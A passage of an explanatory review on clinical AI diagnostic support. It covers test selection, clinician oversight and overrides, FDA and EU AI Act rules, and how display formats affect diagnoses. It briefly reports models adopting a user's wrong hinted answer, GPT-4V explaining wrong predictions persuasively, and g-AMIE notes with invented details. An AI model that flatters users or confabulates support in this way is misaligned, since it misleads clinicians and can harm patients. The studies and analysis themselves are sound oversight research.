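ACTMED averages the shifts for each test and recommends the test with the highest average. It can also take cost into account. Suppose a disease has a probability of 30%. A test that is equally likely to move it to 50% or 10% has an average shift of 0.15 bits. The average shift is less than 0.01 bits for a test that is equally likely to move it to 35% or 25%.

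In both examples, the possible new probabilities average out to the old one, as true Bayesian probabilities must, but a language model's estimates may not. If the model answered 50% whatever the imagined result, the test would score 0.13 bits, nearly as much as the useful test, even though its result would be uninformative. ACTMED can display each imagined result with the estimate that followed it, so a clinician could catch this problem.

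The trace also keeps the scores of the tests that ACTMED did not choose. In one case of suspected hepatitis C, the test for the liver enzyme AST scored 0.316, ahead of bilirubin at 0.191. Once the AST result was known, none of the remaining tests scored above 0.028, so a doctor could see why further testing would add little.

Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students each reviewed 30 simulated traces with three test decisions per trace, giving 450 judgements on 90 decisions. They found the choice of test and the resulting change in risk clinically reasonable 94.5% of the time, and praised the step-by-step display for giving them confidence in the system.

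#### Reasonable is not the same as correct

A high share of "reasonable" verdicts could mean that the decisions were good or that the reviewers missed the bad ones. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues don't report verdicts separately for traces with correct and incorrect final answers, so readers can't tell from the 94.5% which explanation is right.

Bao and colleagues' study gives a better idea of how often clinicians can find wrong predictions defensible. Besides diagnosing patients, Decision2Care predicted whether they would die, and three intensive care clinicians reviewed its traces for 72 patients without knowing the outcomes. The researchers had deliberately included many failures, and 33 of the 72 predictions about death within 90 days were wrong. Yet the clinicians rated the prediction as at least defensible in 182 of their 216 reviews (84%). Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings were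 for wrong predictions, about two-thirds of the 99 reviews of wrong predictions would still have been favourable.

The clinicians weren't necessarily careless. Some patients with a 20% risk of death do die, and predicting a low risk for them was still defensible at the time. In 20 of the 33 cases, at least two of the three clinicians had made the wrong prediction themselves. But a hospital could not use such ratings to find the system's errors.

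Asking clinicians to judge each step of a diagnostic trace is stricter than asking them to judge the whole. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), three clinicians labelled each step as a factual error, redundant, valid or helpful. This can catch a false statement that a reader of the whole trace skims over, but it can miss a fault in how the steps fit together. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes a model's answer about a urological complaint. The answer made plausible statements and ended by advising reassurance and no further imaging, but a physician judged the advice misdirected and wanted more tests, including follow-up imaging.

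#### How senior and junior clinicians used AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports what clinicians did with a trace, whereas the studies so far asked people to rate one. The copilot, AICare, shows a single risk over time instead of a list of diagnoses. For dialysis patients, it plots the risk of death within a year, as estimated at each visit. For women expecting more than one baby, it plots the risk of premature birth. Clicking a point on the curve brings up that visit's test results, and a separate list ranks the results by importance to the prediction. A language model adds a written summary.

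Sixteen participants, mostly doctors but also nurses and students, each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the same records. Nine senior and three junior clinicians had usable screen recordings. The seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the juniors, and compared past trends with current values about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the seniors testing the system's logic while the juniors used it to organise their thinking, but this is a guess, since the recordings covered only three juniors. The seniors may also have inspected more points partly because they found the chart hard to read, as several participants called it messy or overwhelming.

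Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers compared it in only eight of the participants. With so few people, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so it's unclear whether the added confidence was justified.

In the interviews, some clinicians did find faults. One chief physician noticed that the written summary flagged a digestive disease when the patient's record had a zero for it. Another distrusted the weight the model gave to cystatin C, a marker of kidney function. Anyone can confirm the first fault from the record, but the second is harder to settle. AICare takes its importance scores from the model's attention mechanism, which weights the inputs as the model processes them, and the clinicians could not change a test result to see how the predicted risk responded.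 Zhu and colleagues plan to add that feature.

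## What a clinician can override, and what regulators require

A display that helps a doctor find a fault, as AICare's did, does not necessarily let her correct it. She might intervene at up to six points. She can reject the conclusion and write down another diagnosis, which leaves the system's list unchanged. She can correct a finding, change a prior or add a missing diagnosis, and a program that calculates its probabilities will update this patient's list. Editing a rule or a stored likelihood also changes the list for later patients. Moving the deferral threshold changes which cases the system hands to a clinician, but not the probabilities.

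### Two overrides on the worked patient

The 58-year-old woman with chest pain had a 0.07 probability of pulmonary embolism after the leg swelling and the negative D-dimer. The doctor might strike out the swelling after discovering that it belongs in another patient's notes. Or the swelling might be real, but the woman had major surgery last week and the program has no field for recent surgery. The doctor might then raise the prior for embolism from 0.10 to 0.30 and scale the other priors down to 0.23, 0.16 and 0.31, keeping their proportions and a total of one.

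| Diagnosis | After both findings | Swelling struck out | Embolism prior raised to 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Pneumonia | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Without the swelling, the product for embolism is its prior times the likelihood of a negative D-dimer, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The four products add up to 0.515, so the probability of embolism is 0.005 ÷ 0.515, or about 0.01. With the swelling included and the higher prior, the odds of embolism start at 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 9, which is about 3.9 times as high. The likelihoods haven't changed, so the final odds are also 3.9 times as high, about 0.30 instead of 0.08, which gives a probability of 0.23.

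If the department scans anyone whose probability of embolism is above 5%, the patient gets a scan under the original list but not after the doctor corrects the finding. Raising the prior instead strengthens the case for a scan. The doctor should raise the prior only for information that she hasn't entered as a finding. If she has already entered the leg swelling and raises the prior because the leg looks badly swollen, she counts the swelling twice.

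Striking out a finding is also different from recording that it is absent. If the doctor measures both legs and finds them equal, the likelihood of that result is 0.60 for embolism and 0.95 for the other diagnoses, and the probability of embolism falls to 0.6%, compared with 1.0% if the finding is only struck out. The difference is small here but would be large for a finding that almost every patient with the disease has. Software with a single "remove" button can't record which of the two the doctor means.

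Adding a diagnosis takes more work. To give a torn aorta its own row, the doctor needs a prior, which she subtracts from the probability of "other", and a likelihood for each finding already entered. She needs only two likelihoods for this patient, but a complete new row in MoBayes's main table would need likelihoods for 314 findings. Few doctors could supply those numbers during a consultation, so a doctor who suspects an unlisted disease will probably reject the list.

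### What a system that only writes text allows

| Intervention | Program with stored priors and likelihoods | System that only writes text |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the conclusion | Possible | Possible |
| Correct a finding | The program recalculates the list | The doctor edits the conversation and asks for a new list |
| Change a prior | The doctor replaces a number | The doctor describes how common the disease is, with no control over how much that counts |
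| Add a missing diagnosis | Needs a prior and likelihoods | The doctor names the disease and asks again |
| Edit a rule | Someone changes the stored rule or likelihood | Someone changes the instructions and tests what happens |
| Move the deferral threshold | Someone changes a number | Possible if other software acts on the stated confidence |

A doctor can name a missing diagnosis much more easily with a language model, and this may be the most useful override such a system offers. But she can't tell why the new list differs from the old one. Part of the change may be variation that would have occurred if she had asked the same question twice. The model may also be repeating her suggestion. In the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, models usually adopted a wrong answer after a hint that it was correct, so a list that puts embolism at the top after she suggests it isn't necessarily a second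 opinion. She would learn more by adding the new finding without saying what she suspects, and by running the case several times with and without that finding.

### Editing the rules

*Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuro-symbolic system, which combines a language model with explicit logical rules that clinicians can change. The language model turns a clinical note into coded findings and checks each one against the note. Each finding gets a weight, so "mild" breathlessness counts for less than severe breathlessness. A logic program then applies the rules, one of which is to investigate for angina when a patient with risk factors has chest pain on exertion.

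The paper's worked example is a 58-year-old man whose chest feels heavy when he climbs stairs. The system assigns probabilities of 0.72 to stable angina, 0.18 to chest pain from outside the heart and 0.10 to a heart attack. If a cardiologist thinks the pain is atypical, they can reduce the weight of that finding with one click. The probability of angina then falls to 0.55, and the system recommends a treadmill test instead of immediate angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries).

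To calculate these figures, the system takes the strength of the rule that most strongly supports each disease, multiplies it by how common the disease is, and rescales the results to sum to one. The figures are not ordinary Bayesian posteriors, because a rule's strength is not the probability of the findings given the disease. The cardiologist can therefore see that her click lowered the score for angina, but she can't tell whether 0.55 is an accurate probability.

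Clinicians can also make lasting changes by adding an exception to a rule, changing a weight or supplying a counterexample. Each change creates a new time-stamped version of the rules, and the system keeps the old ones. A comparison tool highlights added or deleted rules and changed weights. If the same note produces a different diagnosis in June than it did in May, a clinician can find out which edit caused the difference.

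The system also changes its own weights when it ranks a wrong disease above the right one. Each disease's score in this step is the sum of its weights for the patient's symptoms, and the right disease is supposed to win by a set margin. The size of the correction is:

step = the smaller of a fixed cap and (shortfall ÷ (2 × number of symptoms))

Suppose a patient has four symptoms, the right disease scores 1.8, a wrong one scores 2.0, and the right disease is required to lead by 0.2. It trails by 0.2, so the shortfall is 0.4. The system divides this across eight weights, four for each disease, which gives a step of 0.4 ÷ 8 = 0.05. It adds 0.05 to each of the right disease's weights and subtracts 0.05 from each of the wrong one's. The scores become 2.0 and 1.8, which gives the right disease the required lead.

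This could gradually undo a clinician's edit, because Fan and colleagues describe no way to lock a weight a clinician has set. The version history would record the reversal, but someone would have to look for it. Clinicians can also make the rules worse. A doctor who has just missed an unusual embolism may add a rule that overdiagnoses embolism in the next hundred patients. The system checks whether a new rule is consistent with the others, but a consistent rule can still be medically wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by testing each new version on past patients with confirmed diagnoses before using it.

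Fan and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on three datasets. It ranked a correct diagnosis first more often than GPT-4o on two of them (44.8% versus 39.0%, and 57.2% versus 53.3%) and less often on the third (42.0% versus 48.6%). GPT-4o graded the explanations, giving them average scores of 3.2 to 3.7 out of 4, although the system relies on GPT-4o to extract symptoms. No clinicians used the editing tools in these tests, so there is no evidence yet on whether their edits would improve the diagnoses.

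### Approval before the patient sees anything

AMIE is a medical chatbot from Google that takes a patient's history and proposes diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrailed version, g-AMIE, that interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician, who reviews the case later and can override the system then.

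The chatbot begins the interview by collecting a general history, then drafts a differential diagnosis and asks questions to narrow it down, and finally summarises what it has heard so the patient can correct it. Before each reply is sent, another copy of the language model checks it for a diagnosis or personal recommendation and rewrites it if it finds one, up to three times. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note with the patient's account, the measurements, the assessment (including the differential diagnosis) and the plan, followed by a draft message to the patient.

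The physician sees all this beside the full transcript. She can edit every section of the note and the draft message, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated cholecystitis as less likely. A reviewer could catch that by checking the transcript. But the note is text, so correcting the symptom doesn't update the diagnoses, whereas a Bayesian program would recalculate them.

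#### Results

Patient actors played each of 60 written scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Other physicians rated the results, and an AI rater compared the diagnoses with the scenarios' answers.

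| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the differential diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The comparison is probably unfair to the human clinicians, who had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding advice. Physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study likely underestimates clinicians' abilities.

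Reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in four scenarios and made it worse in 13, although the leading diagnosis was wrong in about 11 scenarios and so left room for improvement. The raters considered the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE cases, usually because the note was poorly edited rather than because information was missing. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the raters' usual standards, such as a preference for short notes, don't suit AI-written ones. That could explain some of the ratings of the notes, but it is a less convincing explanation for the diagnoses.

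The reviewers consistently corrected invented or misreported details, according to the researchers' own reading of the edits. They seemed better at checking the note against the transcript than at improving the diagnosis. Some complained in interviews that they couldn't contact the patient directly, which a doctor with doubts about a diagnosis would normally do.

#### Time cost

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier AMIE study, not the same experiment, and neither study timed an ordinary visit. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's notes than on those by human clinicians, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, they said reviewing and editing took a lot of effort. The 40% estimate doesn't seem to include the follow-up consultations that reviewers requested in four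 cases.

### How to tell whether clinicians override well

A clinician overrides well if she rejects the system's wrong diagnoses and keeps its right ones. She can fail by accepting a wrong diagnosis (a commission error) or rejecting a right one. The override rate, the share of all diagnoses she rejects, doesn't measure how often she makes either mistake.

Suppose a system diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Three clinicians each override it 20 times.

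| Clinician | Override rate | Wrong diagnoses rejected | Right diagnoses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| B | 20% | 4 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| C | 20% | 0 of 20 | 60 of 80 |

Clinician A never makes a mistake about when to override. B does no better than someone who picks 20 patients at random, and C overrides only correct diagnoses. A change in the override rate over time is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 20% to 5%, the system may have improved, or the clinicians may have stopped checking. The 93.3% approval rate for g-AMIE's messages is ambiguous in the same way.

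Measuring the two shares separately solves most of the problem, but rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps the patient only if the clinician then finds a better one. A study should therefore also report how often the final diagnosis is right. The results are more informative if clinicians write down their own diagnosis before they see the list, because researchers can then count how often the list changed a wrong answer to a right one and how often it did the reverse. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether a clinician who agrees with the system followed it or reached the same diagnosis independently.

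When a system gives probabilities, a clinician can partly override them. Suppose the system gives appendicitis a probability of 90% and the clinician lowers it to 60%. The squared error used in the Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.36 if the patient doesn't have appendicitis, and rises from 0.01 to 0.16 if the patient does. Averaged over many patients, the change in error shows whether the clinician's adjustments make the probabilities more accurate.

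All these measures require knowing the true diagnosis, and hospital records are not a reliable source for it. If everyone accepts the system's wrong diagnosis and nobody orders the test that would expose it, the system will look correct in the record. Researchers can avoid this by using written cases with known diagnoses, or by giving every patient the same follow-up whether or not the clinician agreed with the system.

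### The American exemption

In the United States, software that helps diagnose disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

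1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and not to a patient.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

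The first condition concerns the software's input. A program that ranks diagnoses from a radiologist's written report can qualify, but one that ranks them from the scan cannot. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, the guidance includes software that produces a ranked list of possible diagnoses from an image among its examples of devices.

The FDA published an interpretation of these conditions in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The law did not change, but the FDA now treats some outputs differently.

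| Output | 2022 guidance | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Single recommendation | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Probability or risk score for a disease | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if a single score is clinically appropriate |
| Support for an urgent decision | Device | Device |

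In 2022, the FDA based its reasoning about lists on automation bias. In its October webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), an official explained that users are more likely to accept software output without considering other information when it gives a single answer rather than a list of options. The FDA treated probabilities less favorably than lists. Its one-page graphic about the 2022 guidance, *Your Clinical Decision Support Software*, gives "Probability of disease or condition" as an example of a device output. A developer could therefore have read the guidance as a reason to remove the percentages from a ranked list, even though they show the clinician how close the alternatives are.

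Under the revision, software may use symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer several diagnoses, or a single one when the others are highly improbable, as long as a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the output. Software that gives only one diagnosis still fails the third condition and is legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. FDA officials confirmed at a March 2026 town hall (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026) that the same policy covers a single risk score where one score is clinically appropriate. Whether the software gives a single diagnosis or a single risk score, all the other conditions still apply.

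This policy depends on the alternatives being improbable, and the software's own probabilities may be the only evidence that they are. An overconfident system will reduce its list to one diagnosis too often. The guidance calls for developers to describe their validation results in plain language, but it sets no standard for calibration.

The exemption still doesn't cover software for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The guidance lists software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours as an example of a device. Officials added at the town hall that neither making a prediction about the next 24 hours nor being used in acute care automatically makes software a device. The software that produced the list for the woman with chest pain is probably a device, because her list includes a heart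 attack, and another of the guidance's examples is software that uses written heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having one.

#### What counts as independent review

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and telling the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. It also recommends putting the most important information first so that clinicians aren't overloaded. The guidance includes an example of software that fails this condition. The software lists follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but the clinician can't see which information it took from the record or which variables most influenced its suggestions.

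MoBayes could meet this condition fairly easily by showing its table and the patient's findings. It is less clear whether systems that only write text can meet it. Officials said at the town hall that software using a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. A model's written reasons often leave out what influenced its answer, even though they might appear to enable such review. The guidance doesn't recommend that developers test for these omissions.

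The fourth condition requires only that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, not change it. A program that displayed the leg swelling but didn't let the doctor remove it could still qualify.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. Another article requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

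Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. A warning on the screen might raise awareness, but a doctor who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong diagnosis.

Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device that an independent body has to assess before sale. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the requirements for these products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers can find the date in force in the amended text of the Act.

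### What the rules leave untested

Neither the American exemption nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of wrong diagnoses that clinicians must catch, or a maximum share of right ones that they may reject. The American condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. According to the guidance, developers sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. When someone at the town hall asked what kind of usability test would show this, the FDA had no specific recommendation. The agency may ask for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies for the exemption.

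The rules also assume that clinicians have time. In the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the decision is not urgent and the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. But a family doctor with a full clinic may spend only a minute on a decision that could safely wait until tomorrow. In experiments, clinicians have often accepted wrong advice even when they could have rejected it.

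A direct test would be fairly simple. Clinicians would use the real interface at their normal pace on cases with known answers. The system's diagnosis would be wrong in some of these cases, and the clinicians wouldn't know in advance how many. The researchers would report how many wrong diagnoses the clinicians rejected, how many right ones they kept, and how often they corrected the finding responsible for an error. A comparison group without the software would show whether clinicians diagnosed better with it.

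## How the format of the display changes diagnoses

An AI can show a doctor a single diagnosis, a ranked list, a list with a percentage beside each entry, or a paragraph of reasoning. Researchers test whether the format affects diagnoses by randomly assigning clinicians to different displays and giving them comparable cases. Changing only the format is hard, and very few experiments have tested showing a probability beside each diagnosis.

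### A single diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose the same 20 cases. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from options. Twenty-four worked without AI. Each of the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

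| Display | Radiologists | Accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 24 | +5.0 points (not significant) | 75% |
| Ranked list of five | 30 | +2.5 points (not significant) | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | +12.2 points | 80% |

The reasoning group also did significantly better than the list group, by 9.7 points, and better than the single-diagnosis group, by 7.2 points. The list and the reasoning were both about 200 words long, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference between those two groups.

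Spitzer and colleagues then counted how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's. For the list, they counted a match with the first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's advice | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
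| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses gave the same wrong diagnosis at least twice as often as the other radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors pick from it instead of thinking of a sixth diagnosis. They also suggest that step-by-step reasoning lets doctors check the argument and catch its mistakes.

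The second row of the table doesn't fit that last idea well. The radiologists agreed with the diagnosis slightly more often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning, they should have agreed less often when it was wrong. Agreement did fall in the other two groups, which had less reasoning to check.

### GPT-4's diagnoses changed with the format

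One case was a 59-year-old woman with a painful blind eye, a mass in the eye socket and growths in her liver. She had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 gave that diagnosis when asked to reason step by step, but when asked for a list, it put "metastatic carcinoma" first and did not include melanoma among the other four conditions. So the radiologists in these two groups received different advice as well as a different format.

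GPT-4's reasoning ended in the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases, and its list put the right diagnosis first in 13. If every radiologist had copied GPT-4's top diagnosis, the reasoning group would have scored 15 percentage points higher than the list group. The observed difference was 9.7 points, so the difference in GPT-4's accuracy between the two formats could account for all of it.

The figures on wrong advice have the same weakness. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in the list format, five in the single-diagnosis format and four in the format with reasoning, so the groups did not see the same set of mistakes. The radiologists also gave only one answer per case, after seeing the advice, so an answer that matches the advice doesn't show that they followed it.

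Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in the correctness of GPT-4's advice explained the reasoning group's advantage over the list group. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the reasoning group's odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times the list group's. But this adjustment doesn't account for some wrong diagnoses being more tempting than others. The second check used only cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. Accuracy in these cases was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so the reasoning group no longer had an advantage over the list group.

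Spitzer and colleagues point out that this second check excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. It is also a weak test of catching errors, because scores that high are possible only if the advice was right in nearly all the remaining cases. A ranked list therefore seems to work as well as the other formats when its first diagnosis is right. The 63% and 80% figures are a reason to worry that a ranked list makes a wrong first diagnosis harder to reject, but this is still uncertain.

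The list had no probabilities, and GPT-4 did not calculate any to rank the diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the second was right. A radiologist who saw 40% beside the first and 35% beside the second might have considered the second more carefully.

### Keeping the diagnosis the same

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by fixing the diagnosis before adding different explanations. An image classifier predicted the diagnosis from a photograph of the skin. One group saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence in it. The other groups saw the prediction with a heat map of the image regions that had influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

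The experiment included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. The public had the easier task of judging whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The classifier was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
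| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the classifier more, whether its predictions were right or wrong. GPT-4V was given the classifier's predictions to explain, so it generated explanations supporting the wrong ones too. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry as evidence of cancer.

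Whether the extra persuasion helps depends on how often the classifier is right. If its accuracy is *p*, the average effect of each display is:

written explanation = 13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)

prediction and confidence = 8.6 × *p* − 14.6 × (1 − *p*)

People do better on average with the written explanation when the classifier's accuracy, *p*, is above about 0.58, and worse when it is below. This assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate classifier, which they might not if they noticed its mistakes.

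#### Results for physicians

The physicians had to type in up to three diagnoses for each image, from a much wider range of skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. With AI, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence alone and 17.7 points with the written explanation.

Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with only the prediction. On average they did, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same two figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and does mention that the difference was not significant.

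Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists gained the most from written reasoning, while Xu and colleagues' physicians gained the least. The two experiments involved different tasks and doctors, but the difference in their design may matter more. In the radiology experiment, asking for reasoning also produced better diagnoses, whereas in the skin experiment the explanation came after the diagnosis and so could not improve it.

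Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resist wrong advice, because the physicians' accuracy barely changed when the classifier was wrong. But their accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. A physician who would have misdiagnosed the rash without the classifier, and who adopts its wrong diagnosis with it, is counted as wrong both times, so the result doesn't show that these physicians noticed the classifier's errors.

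The written explanation may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with the written explanation the correlation was 0.49. If that result holds up, a physician who reads the explanation would have a better sense of when to ask a dermatologist, even if her diagnoses were no more accurate.

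#### What clinicians think of the display

Clinicians' opinions are a poor guide to which format improves their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images without AI, then with an AI's diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. The explanations significantly increased their confidence and their trust in the system. According to Xu and colleagues, the study found no significant difference in accuracy. In the radiology experiment, all three groups with AI found the advice about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed.

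### Seeing the list before or after making a diagnosis

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the classifier's prediction. Some made their own diagnosis first and then saw the prediction, while others saw it from the start and then reconsidered their answer with it hidden. Final accuracy differed between the two orders by 0.5 points among the public and 2.0 points among the physicians, and neither difference was significant.

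Even so, the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the classifier's prediction. They base this on the share of "deferential" participants, who got no image right when the classifier was wrong. Among physicians with the written explanation, this share was 19 percentage points higher when the prediction came first. But the 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, so 19 points is only three or four people.

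The measure is also a weak sign of deference on such a hard task. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and ignores the classifier completely has about a 78% chance of getting two given images wrong, which would count as deference.

Some evidence also supports showing suggestions early. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. An early list can bring up a disease the doctor would not have considered, but it can also fix her attention on the wrong one. The best order may depend on whether doctors in a given clinic more often overlook the right disease or fixate on a wrong suggestion.

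A list that updates with every finding makes it harder to choose when to show the suggestions, because it is on the screen from the first symptom. The software could hide the list until the doctor enters her own diagnosis. That would take her more time and delay suggestions that help most when they come early. But recording her diagnosis first would make it easier to measure how well she overrides the system.

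### Persuasive explanations and experienced readers

A team at Seoul National University Hospital studied how the quality of an explanation affects radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that the study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, had ten readers assess chest images from 100 patients. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers went through the cases once without help and again with one of two models. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right in 27%.

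In the study, better explanations reduced the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and increased the odds that they would accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied, so if readers would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, they would accept about 53% with better explanations.

For a patient with a mass in her chest wall, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, with an explanation that scored four out of five for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, with an explanation that scored five. Three of the five readers had started with the wrong diagnosis, and all five ended with the right one. Readers could not have told which suggestion was correct from how well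 the explanations were written.

Greater expertise was associated with lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would reduce the same 40% to about 26%. The study had only ten readers, so this finding depends on a few experts.

A study at Asan Medical Center, also in Seoul, did not find the same pattern. iNews24's *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디* (2026) reports that 21 doctors looked for a rare kidney cancer in 30 difficult tissue samples, with and without AI. Their accuracy rose from 60.0% to 73.3% with AI. The researchers divided them into accepting doctors, who followed 80% of the AI's wrong judgements, and cautious doctors, who followed 60%. The cautious doctors also gained less when the AI was right. A doctor's type was unrelated to years of experience or specialty.

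Both results can be true. Few pathologists have seen this cancer, which the World Health Organization added to its classification only in 2016, so long experience may not have made doctors better at recognising it. Knowing the particular disease may protect a doctor from wrong advice even if seniority in general does not.

Experts may also have less to gain. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment in which AI annotations on chest X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency physicians. Radiologists' improvement was small and not significant, but they became more confident.

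### Adding a probability to each diagnosis

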